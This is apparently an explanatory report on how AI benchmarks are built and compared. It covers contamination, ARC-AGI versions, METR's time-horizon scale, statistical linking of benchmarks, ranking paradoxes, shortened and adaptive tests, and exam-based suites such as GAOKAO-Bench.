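The simplest safeguard is to test old systems on the new items, since a stored model does not change between tests. Suppose last year's model scored 60 percent on the old set and a new model scores 70 percent on the new one. If last year's model scores 66 percent on the new set, about 6 points of the 10-point difference come from easier questions. Developers often withdraw commercial models, so models that anyone can download and keep are the most dependable for this comparison. Human baselines cost more to renew because people have to answer the new items too, and the second group may differ from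 the first.

### Renewal on a schedule

LiveCodeBench collects new problems from coding contests and records when each one was published. Evaluators can avoid contamination by scoring a model only on problems published after its training data ends.

Models with different training cutoffs have different sets of problems that are too recent to be in their training data. Suppose a benchmark adds 40 new problems a month, and at the end of September evaluators compare a model whose training data runs through January with one whose data runs through June. Only the 120 problems from July, August and September are new to both. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Testing each model on every problem that is new to it gives a larger sample for the model with the earlier cutoff, but the two scores are then based on different sets of problems.

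The difficulty of contest problems can also drift. Organisers could detect this by keeping some old problems in every edition, since a jump in scores on only the new problems probably comes from a change in difficulty. But the retained problems are the most likely to leak. Rerunning old models on the new problems avoids this risk but has to be repeated for every edition.

### ARC-AGI and its successors

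The organisers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, write a harder test when systems catch up with the current one. François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialist facts, only concepts that children acquire by about age four, such as what counts as an object. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who took the private test scored 97 and 98 percent.

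ARC-AGI-2, from early 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complex. Between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each puzzle, and the final set contains only puzzles that at least two of them solved. People therefore scored 100 percent as a group, which is a different kind of figure from the 97 and 98 percent on the first version. The group would still have scored 100 percent if only two out of ten testers had solved each puzzle, while the average tester would have scored 20 percent. The real average was presumably much higher, but a typical person would not score 100 percent.

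Systems scored much lower on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network built for such puzzles, got 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 public competition reached 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 31 percent at $0.81 per puzzle, and 54 percent at $31 per puzzle with added software that checked and revised its answers. A comparison between years therefore needs to include the price per puzzle as well as the benchmark version.

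Chollet and colleagues also found a problem that new puzzles of the same kind wouldn't solve. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning referred to the puzzles' usual colours, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. They concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. This could help it even on secret puzzles, because those closely resemble the public ones. They couldn't measure how much it helped or tell whether the developers had included the data deliberately. The finding is still a good reason to change the format rather than just replace the puzzles.

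ARC-AGI-3 changed the format for the first time since 2019, from fixed puzzles to interactive environments. The organisers planned a scoring rule that compares how efficiently people and AI systems act, so a percentage on this version isn't simply the share of puzzles solved.

| Version | What the test taker does | Human results | Some AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Finds a rule from example grids | Two people scored 97% and 98% | Tiny Recursive Model: 45% |
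| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with more complex rules | At least two people solved each puzzle | Tiny Recursive Model: 8%; Gemini 3 Pro: 31%, or 54% with added software |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Explores an environment and finds the goal | Human efficiency is the planned point of comparison | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% with the standard software, 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning |

The organisers aim to keep finding tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI until none are left. In December 2024, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when creating such tasks becomes impossible. On this view, progress can be judged by how hard it has become to create new ones.

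A low score at launch shows that systems still have a weakness, but it's a poor measure of how far they are from people, because the designers looked for tasks that systems fail. How quickly systems catch up is more informative. The second version came more than five years after the first, and the third came about a year after the second. But those intervals also depend on how much effort developers put into the test and on when the organisers decide to replace it. If the organisers can no longer find a new task that systems fail, that will be strong evidence that systems have caught up with people, though somebody else might still find one.

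### METR's scale in human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports its results in terms of how long tasks take people, so it doesn't need a new percentage scale for each harder test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a system has a 50 percent chance of completing.

The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains it, starts with professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who attempt the tasks while METR times them. The human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI system then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

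P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the system's horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. If a system has a two-hour horizon and β is 0.6, its chance of success is 65 percent on a one-hour task and 35 percent on a four-hour one. Its 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, is only about 24 minutes.

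The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an AI can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

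Researchers can add a 40-hour task to this scale once someone has timed a person doing it, even if no AI has completed it, but timing such long tasks is expensive. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and models soon became too capable for those tasks to measure.

METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January, which changed the apparent speed of progress. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 days to 131. The old estimate's margin of error reached down to 129 days, so the difference may be noise, but anyone who compared the two headline figures would have thought AI progress had sped up.

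Even the larger set soon proved too easy. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR discussed Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours, which had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The set had few very long tasks, and more of them had guessed rather than measured human times. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

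METR added harder tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The end points alone imply a slightly slower rate of one doubling every 4.2 months, since going from 1 hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings over 20 months. The two rates may differ because a trend fitted to many models doesn't have to pass through its end points, and because the tasks changed during that period.

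The update also included open-ended tasks, on which models did much worse. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are closer to a new subject than to harder software tasks. A single horizon for software and judgment together would depend on how many tasks of each kind METR included. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

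The scale also depends on whether the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A system therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The Remote Labor Index found that the length of freelance projects made no difference to how well models did.

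The human times are uncertain too. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An error as large as the typical difference between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, whose faster times would make the newest models' horizons too short and growth look too slow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

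The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the number of hours. This is useful for measuring how fast AI is improving, but not for judging whether it has reached human level.

### Linking tests through shared systems

Statistical linking lets us compare two systems that have taken different tests, provided other systems have taken both. Suppose all items within each test are equally hard, and system X gets 80 percent on an old test and 50 percent on a new one. X's odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, are 80/20 = 4 on the old test and 50/50 = 1 on the new one. Moving from the new test to the old one therefore multiplies X's odds by 4.

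System Y has taken only the new test and scored 80 percent, so its odds of a right answer there are 4 to 1. Its odds on the old test should be four times as high, or 16 to 1, which gives an expected score of 16/17, about 94 percent.

This assumes that both tests measure a single ability, so that the same factor of 4 applies to every system. If the old test instead measures reading and the new one mathematics, Y might be better than X at mathematics but worse at reading. Y might then get 50 percent on the old test instead of 94, and no one could detect the mistake from the three known scores.

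Links between real benchmark versions can be rough, as the ARC-AGI scores show. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, so its odds of solving a puzzle were about 9 times higher on the first version. CompressARC, another small system, scored 20 and 4 percent, a factor of 6. The competition winner's 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 would correspond to about 75 percent on ARC-AGI-1 by the first link and 65 percent by the second. The second link is especially weak because 4 percent of 120 puzzles is only about five puzzles. Puzzles within each version also differ in difficulty, so multiplying the odds is only approximate.

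Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to many tests at once. They estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, using a version of the item response formula that treats each benchmark as one item:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. In the example with X and Y, if α is 1, the new test is 1.39 units harder than the old one, because 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4. A benchmark with a wide mix of easy and hard items has a smaller α, so its scores rise more gradually.

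Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Models don't all have to be tested on every benchmark, but the benchmarks must have enough models in common to connect them. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is the hardest to estimate, because when nearly every model scores close to zero, the data can't distinguish a hard benchmark from an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty in such cases.

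The formula determines only the differences between models and benchmarks, and only up to a choice of unit. Adding the same number to every C and D changes nothing, so someone has to fix two points on the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method to regularly updated data, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 therefore puts it ahead of GPT-5 by about five-eighths of the distance between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

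Linking works fairly well on past data. Ho and colleagues predicted scores with an average R² of 0.81 (1 would be perfect) on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Their capability estimates also match METR's time horizons closely, with an R² of 0.85. Their formula for converting capability to time horizon gives GPT-5 about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes.

In the same comparison, scores on LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average would. The changing questions may be partly responsible, but they can't be the whole explanation, because SWE-bench Verified also did worse than guessing the average and its tasks stay the same.

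### When one number isn't enough

Linking errors show what a single measure of ability leaves out. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues' method predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham's earlier analysis of much the same data found two main patterns in the scores: general strength and "Claudiness", Burnham's term for strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

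Because models have different strengths, the choice of tests affects the scale. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, although the questions are the same. If Epoch AI added several coding tests to the index, models that are good at coding would rise, including old ones that nobody had retested. Each addition to a linked scale can therefore change past scores, so a careful comparison over time should use a single edition of the index for all models.

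*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built another linked scale and left open whether capability is one dimension or several. Its ranking of 504 models had a correlation of 0.930 with the Epoch index, but the paper notes that almost any competent measure would pass this check. The typical standard error was 0.084 for the most capable fifth of models and 0.187 for the least capable fifth. The paper had predicted the opposite, expecting saturation to make the best models the hardest to place, but developers and leaderboards test new models on more benchmarks. The earliest part of a long trend is therefore the least certain, and running more tests on models from several years ago would improve it.

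Even a correct ranking doesn't show how much better one model is than another. Claims that AI progress is speeding up need a scale on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists for AI. Equal steps on a linked scale multiply the odds of success on a given test by the same amount, but they needn't represent equally important improvements. For example, a step that takes a model from failing to succeeding at original research might matter far more than a step of the same size in school mathematics.

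Ho and colleagues tested whether progress had changed speed and found that it nearly doubled among the best models, from 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 afterwards. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method wrongly detected one 38 percent of the time on average, so they recommend it only for flagging possible changes. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call linking a sound framework for extrapolating capabilities, though the two papers share an author, Samuel Albanie.

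The Epoch index also doesn't place people on its scale, so it can't show how close a model is to human level. Some forecasters try to get around this by converting index scores into METR's time horizons, which are measured in hours. This works only if both scales hold far beyond the data used to connect them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such conversions with figures OpenAI and Google reported for AI use inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

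Part of that gap must come from the work itself, because company research is messier than METR's self-contained tasks, and METR had already found that models do worse on messy tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't refute METR's measurements of software tasks, but it is strong evidence against reading a converted index score as the number of hours of ordinary human work an AI can do.

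## Where do the criteria conflict?

Improving a benchmark on one criterion often makes it worse on another, because builders have limited budgets and readers want a single ranking of systems. Without those two constraints, builders could come close to meeting all five criteria at once. A larger budget or a better design removes some of the conflicts, but others are logical and would remain with any budget.

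### More tasks can make the order less certain

The more varied a benchmark's tasks are, the more often the better AI model on one task is the worse one on another. To rank the models overall, a benchmark has to combine these conflicting results. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to counting votes in an election, with the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Some benchmarks average the models' scores. Others, including HELM, a large suite of language-model tests from Stanford University, use only each model's rank on each task.

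When a benchmark combines tasks by average rank, adding a system can reverse the order of two others. Suppose system A beats system B on three tasks out of five, so A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then somebody adds system C, which comes last on those three tasks and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads.

| System | Rank on tasks 1–3 | Rank on tasks 4–5 | Average rank |
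|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B on three tasks out of five.

If a benchmark combines model rankings from several tasks into one, we might want the rule for combining them to meet three conditions. Model A should finish above model B whenever it ranks higher on every task. No single task should decide the whole order. The order of A and B should depend only on how each task ranks those two against each other. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more models, no rule can meet all three conditions for every possible set of rankings. Averaging the ranks meets the first two, so the order of A and B must sometimes depend on where a third model ranks.

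Deciding each pair by majority vote would keep C out of the comparison, but majorities can form a cycle. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) give an example from MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They compared three models on formal logic by accuracy, speed and brevity, treating these measures, instead of tasks, as the voters. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched many combinations of measures, so a benchmark with one fixed set would probably produce fewer.

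Real rankings can also be more orderly than Arrow's theorem assumes. Suppose the models can be lined up, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure has one best point on the line and ranks models lower the further they are from it. A majority vote among the measures then produces a consistent order. Gordienko and colleagues found that this condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried, or 41 percent. That is encouraging for a benchmark with a fixed list of models, but one that runs for years keeps adding models, and nobody knows whether the new ones will fit the pattern.

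Averaging scores avoids Arrow's problem, since adding C doesn't change A's average. Zhang and Hardt tested these benchmarks for a different kind of instability. They simulated replacing some of the correct answers in a task's answer key with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but preserves their order. Then they searched for the mixture of noise across tasks that would change the overall ranking most. On GLUE, whose tasks mostly rank models similarly, the worst mixture they found reversed 11 percent of all pairs of models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks range from school mathematics to common sense, the worst mixture reversed 54 percent. Benchmarks whose tasks disagreed more tended to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.96.

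That correlation seems to include two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, which were bound to sit at opposite ends. The noise was also extreme, with up to about 99 percent of a task's answers randomised. Adding noise to a task changes the ranking in the same way as giving it less weight, so the experiment shows how far the order can move when some tasks count up to a hundred times as much as others. Few people would weight a benchmark so unevenly, but even when every task kept at least half of its real answers, the worst mixture reversed the order of 13 percent of pairs on the leaderboard and moved one model about 45 places in a table of 100.

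More funding would not remove this conflict. If system A is better than system B on one task and worse on another, their ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted. In the earlier example of English and physics, system A leads only if English counts for more than three-quarters of the marks. Publishing the weights in advance stops people from choosing them to suit a favourite, but it doesn't show that the weights are right. The ranking is independent of the weights only when one system is at least as good as the other on every task. This is more likely for systems several years apart than for this year's leaders, so the choice of weights affects a measure of long-term progress less than it affects a leaderboard.

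Reporting a separate score for each ability avoids having to weight the abilities but makes each score less precise. If builders divide 1,000 items equally among ten abilities, each score depends on only 100 items. For systems that score around 50 percent, the smallest gap between two systems that can be distinguished from chance then rises from about 4 points to about 14. Ten times as many items would restore the precision, so a larger budget can solve this part of the problem.

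### Can a short test replace a long one?

Broad suites are expensive to run. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports that testing one model on HELM takes more than 4,000 GPU hours, or costs over $10,000 for a commercial model. The paper introduces shorter versions of several popular benchmarks, including one that cuts MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100.

The method starts with the answers that about 300 models had already given to every question. It fits a version of item response theory in which a question can draw on several abilities, which gives each question a short list of numbers for its difficulty and the abilities it requires. A program then sorts the questions into 100 groups with similar numbers and chooses the question nearest the centre of each group. If a group contains 3 percent of the full test, its chosen question counts for 3 percent of the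 score. The method also uses the fitted formula to estimate how the model being tested would have done on the questions it didn't take, and blends this estimate with the weighted score.

The short tests predicted scores on the full benchmarks to within about 2 percentage points on average. On MMLU, the error was almost never above 4 points. This is accurate enough to place a model roughly, but the leading models' scores often differ by less than that.

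A random sample of a benchmark's items also estimates the full score better than one might expect. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), Zhang, Dorner and Hardt compared 11 ways of shortening tests on 19 benchmarks. Random samples of 100 items missed the full score by 3.3 points on average, and samples of 200 missed it by 2.1. The benchmarks differ from those in the tinyBenchmarks study, but the comparison suggests that careful selection needs about half as many items as random sampling. That is a useful reduction, but much smaller than the one from 14,000 questions to 100.

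Zhang and colleagues then tested what happens when the new models are better than the old ones. They built each short test from the results of the weaker half of the models and used it to predict the scores of the top 30 percent. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
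|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, simple average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample, prediction from older models | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| The tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Prediction with a correction | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The second method predicts the full score from the sample, using a relationship fitted to older models' results. It works well on similar models but fails badly on stronger ones, because none of the older models were that good. Adding items to the sample hardly helps, since the error comes from the prediction rather than the sample size. The tinyBenchmarks method is much more accurate on stronger models, but it no longer beats a simple random sample there. The method in the last row predicts the model's result on every item, checks the predictions against the items the model did take, and corrects the estimate for the average error.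 On stronger models, it was the only one of the 11 methods that beat a simple random sample on average, and its advantage was small.

Maia Polo and colleagues had found little loss of accuracy on newer models. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues made sure that every new model was better than the earlier ones, whereas Maia Polo and colleagues tested the most recent models, which were not necessarily all better. Maia Polo and colleagues also warn that a rapid rise in ability could cause errors, and they recommend updating the short tests with results from newer models. The short tests then save less, because somebody has to run the full benchmark on those models.

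Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. Their method selects questions whose results closely track the total score without duplicating one another. It beat the alternatives on benchmarks scored right or wrong when it had enough earlier models to learn from. But it tended to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest, and they advise against using such subsets for models much better or worse than those used to build them. A benchmark that relied on this method would therefore tend to understate a breakthrough, when an accurate score matters most.

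Evaluators could also skip whole benchmarks and predict the missing scores from the ones they have. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) studies this approach and considers having too few scores and too few similar benchmarks as possible causes of error. If these cause errors, predictions will be least reliable for benchmarks that test something new, which are the ones a comprehensive suite most needs to add.

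### Choosing the next question from the last answer

Many human exams save time by giving stronger candidates harder questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how this works for AI. The program estimates the model's ability, picks the unused question that provides the most information at that level, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats.

In the earlier example, one item of the right difficulty provided as much information as 23 that were far too easy, so choosing items well can greatly reduce the number a benchmark needs.

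In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the approach to follow six models during training. On MMLU, with a fiftieth of the items, its scores fluctuated less than those from random selection and better predicted how models would rank on a related test. It also tended not to select items that poorly separate stronger models from weaker ones, many of which had wrong answers in the key.

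In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), Li, Tang and colleagues used a test that stops once its estimate is precise enough. They worked with more than 3,000 models, and the test needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions in their version of HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference. Again, a random sample is a fairer comparison than the full test. After conversion to percentages, the adaptive test's estimates differed from the full HellaSwag score by 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.4 for 100 random questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the average errors were 2.3 points with 48 adaptive questions and 2.1 with 100 random ones. The adaptive test needed about half as many questions for similar accuracy, although its advantage was larger on the ability scale it was designed to measure.

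The program that chooses the questions also lost some accuracy on newer models. Li and colleagues calibrated a set of science questions on models released before May 2024, then tested later models with it. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. That loss is tolerable, but a model whose ability far exceeded the level of the hardest question would be a bigger problem, because the program would have no suitable question to choose.

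Adaptive tests can also become too narrow. If algebra questions are the most informative, a program that selects only for information will keep choosing algebra. Li and colleagues therefore recommend rules that balance the content, which means accepting some less informative questions to cover more topics.

The results of adaptive tests are also harder to explain. *TestAgent* (2025), which describes an adaptive system for assessing people, notes that giving test takers different questions raises concerns about fairness. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, two models each got 83.3 percent on the full version of a common-sense test but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the harder questions. Statisticians may accept this, but general readers would reasonably ask why equal scores don't mean equal ability. However, adaptive tests make secrecy easier, since each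 model sees only a small part of the question collection. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the overlap between tests was 11 to 23 percent.

These methods help least when testing is most expensive, because they need many items and detailed results from many models. The Remote Labor Index has 240 freelance projects and results from only a few systems, so there is little data for working out which projects could represent the rest.

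### Real work comes in small samples

Realistic tasks are expensive, so tests of useful work tend to be small. Suppose one system completes 60 percent of 20 tasks and another completes 45 percent. A gap of 15 points sounds large, but it is only three tasks, and its standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20) = 0.156

or 15.6 points. The systems are therefore about one standard error apart, which could easily be luck. It would take 84 tasks for the same gap to reach 1.96 standard errors. Even that is optimistic for someone planning a test, because if the true gap is 15 points, the measured one will fall below the threshold about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it requires about 170 tasks.

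The average project in the Remote Labor Index is worth $600. At that price, 20 tasks would cost $12,000, 84 about $50,000 and 170 about $102,000, before the expense of running and grading them. A big laboratory can easily pay this, so the conflict between usefulness and discriminability is mostly about money.

Comparing the systems task by task helps, but not enough to show that one is better. In the best case, the stronger system completes every task the weaker one does, plus three more. If two equally good systems differed on three tasks, one of them would complete all three by chance one time in four.

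Partial credit makes differences between systems easier to detect. If graders mark each task out of 100 and a system's marks typically vary by 25 points from task to task, about 22 tasks are enough for a 15-point gap between two systems to reach 1.96 standard errors. But partial credit can also make the score less useful, because a system could gain many points by improving work that still nobody would buy. A client who ordered an animated advertisement, for example, may have no use for 70 percent of one. Reporting the share of acceptable work alongside the average mark would reveal this problem.

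Small realistic tests are better at measuring large changes than at ranking systems with similar scores. The best success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent, a change of about five standard errors, but the index is much less able to separate two systems three or four points apart.

A benchmark consisting of a single very demanding task is an extreme case. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this "would be AGI", according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. If the training text really stopped in 1911, the answer couldn't leak into it, and success would be impressive evidence of scientific creativity.

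A test of whether a system can make one major discovery, when trained only on data from before that discovery, is pass or fail. It can't show whether this year's systems are closer to passing than last year's. Nearly every person would fail too, so failure doesn't show that a system is below the level of an ordinary adult. A series of discoveries of varying difficulty, each with its own cutoff date, could measure partial progress, but it would require training a separate model for each date, which would make an already expensive test much more expensive.

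### Which conflicts matter most?

Some criteria support each other. Cheap tests are easier for outsiders to run, and harder items can separate systems again after a test has saturated. Useful tasks can make results easier to understand, since most people know what it means to finish 16 percent of freelance jobs. But real tasks may contain clients' private files or need paid judges, which makes the test harder to share.

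The conflict between openness and discriminability is harder to resolve, because public answers can leak into training data. Extendibility creates less conflict if builders report scores on new subjects separately and test old systems on the new items.

In the table, "strong" means that improving one side usually harms the other unless builders spend much more or give something up.

| Pair | Strength of the conflict | What can ease it |
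|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and practicality | Usefulness: weak, since real work can be varied. Feasibility: strong | Money; short tests for systems similar to earlier ones |
| Comprehensiveness and discriminability | Strong for a single ranking; weak for separate scores with enough items | Separate scores and more items; nothing makes one set of weights right for everyone |
| Comprehensiveness and accessibility | Weak: broad tests cost more to run and have more results to explain | A short summary alongside the full profile |
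| Comprehensiveness and extendibility | Absent for separate scores; strong for a total that gains new subjects | Keeping the old total and reporting new subjects separately |
| Practicality and discriminability | Usefulness: strong with few tasks. Feasibility: strong for small gaps | Money; partial credit; adaptive tests where enough data exist |
| Practicality and accessibility | Usefulness: weak, mainly because of private files and paid judges. Feasibility: absent | Public sample tasks and shared grading services |
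| Practicality and extendibility | Usefulness: weak, since new real tasks are expensive. Feasibility: weak, since old systems need retesting | A regular budget for new tasks; stored models |
| Discriminability and accessibility | Strong when answers are public; weak when only a sample is | Private items with an independent evaluator; unsolved problems for the strongest systems |
| Discriminability and extendibility | Absent for separating current systems; weak for comparing them with earlier ones | Harder items, with some systems taking both versions |
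| Accessibility and extendibility | Weak: outsiders can contribute items, but public items need replacing sooner | Open submissions, with some items kept private |

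## How well have language-model test suites met the criteria?

Yuan and Liu released the Gaokao Benchmark with the 2022 paper that probably introduced the five criteria, so it is a natural suite to judge first. It uses past English papers from China's college entrance exam. ExpressAI splits these papers into 70 small datasets by exam and question type. Some datasets contain multiple-choice questions on reading or listening, while others require the system to fill gaps in a text, correct grammatical errors or write an essay.

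### An exam with little room at the top

Yuan and Liu's own system, Qin, scored 138.5 out of 150 on a 2018 exam. They also gave Qin the June 2022 exam a few days after students sat it, which made contamination very unlikely. Qin scored 134, and OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 108.

The 2022 exam paper separated these two systems fairly clearly. If it consisted of 75 equally weighted questions, the gap between their scores would be about 2.8 standard errors. But Qin already scored about 40 marks above the student average and could gain only 16 more. The benchmark was meant to track progress toward human-level intelligence, but it left very little room to measure further gains when it was released.

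The benchmark does best on accessibility. Anyone can download the data for free, score a system with a ready-made program and post the result on a leaderboard. Developers can also keep a submission off the leaderboard by marking it as private. This is convenient for a team checking its own work, but it allows the kind of selective reporting that critics found on Chatbot Arena.

The test also takes little effort to run, except for marking the essays. By default, essays are scored with BLEU, a machine-translation measure that counts how many of a text's words and short word sequences also appear in a reference text. This makes some sense for translation, because two good translations of a sentence usually share many words, but two good essays may share very few. If the reference essay invites a friend to a museum on Saturday, an equally good invitation to a concert on Sunday will get a low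 score. ExpressAI offers to find high-school teachers to mark essays for developers who write in, so getting a trustworthy mark depends on the organisers' help.

The exam provides new papers every year, and ExpressAI explains how to add them to the benchmark. But a record from November 2024 shows that the project's main public code repository opened on 13 June 2022 and was last updated on 8 July 2022. This suggests that the project lost momentum quickly, though people may still have added papers, which go into two other repositories.

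Its worst weakness is comprehensiveness, since it tests nothing except English.

### Adding the other subjects

GAOKAO-Bench, from Fudan University and East China Normal University, shows that the choice of subjects can change which model ranks higher. It covers nine subjects from China's national exams of 2010 to 2022, with 1,781 questions that software can mark and 1,030 that need a human marker. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* compares GPT-3.5 with ERNIE-Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu. GPT-3.5 scored 77 percent on the machine-marked English questions and ERNIE-Bot 31 percent, but ERNIE-Bot led by 57 to 53 across all subjects.

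Two teachers marked each written answer, and the researchers averaged their marks. The better version of GPT-4 got 447 out of 750 in the science stream and 485 in the humanities. The researchers also tried a newer GPT-4 model as a marker. It ranked all five systems in the same order as the teachers did, and its science totals were within 15 marks of theirs, but in the humanities it gave every system 22 to 50 marks more than the teachers did. The automatic judge later used in the Remote Labor Index also ranked systems nearly correctly but got their absolute scores wrong.

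The results also support the idea that a yearly exam is easy to extend. Each model's total was fairly stable across the papers from 2013 to 2022, so the exams seem to have stayed similarly difficult. When the researchers added the machine-marked questions from 2023, all six models they compared scored 0.6 to 6.7 percentage points lower on them than on the older papers. The researchers attributed this to normal variation in difficulty, but the models may also have seen some of the older questions in training. Student averages for each year would help settle this, because a harder exam should lower students' marks too.

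All of these scores are now out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that by November 2026, AI had contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluids. School mathematics exams probably can't distinguish between the best systems any more.

*AGIEval*, from Microsoft, extends the exam approach beyond school. It sets out two principles, that tasks should be close to human thinking and problem solving and that they should be relevant to real situations. It therefore combines the Gaokao with American college and law school admission tests, Chinese lawyer and civil service exams, and mathematics competitions. It has 20 tasks with 8,062 questions, some in Chinese and some in English.

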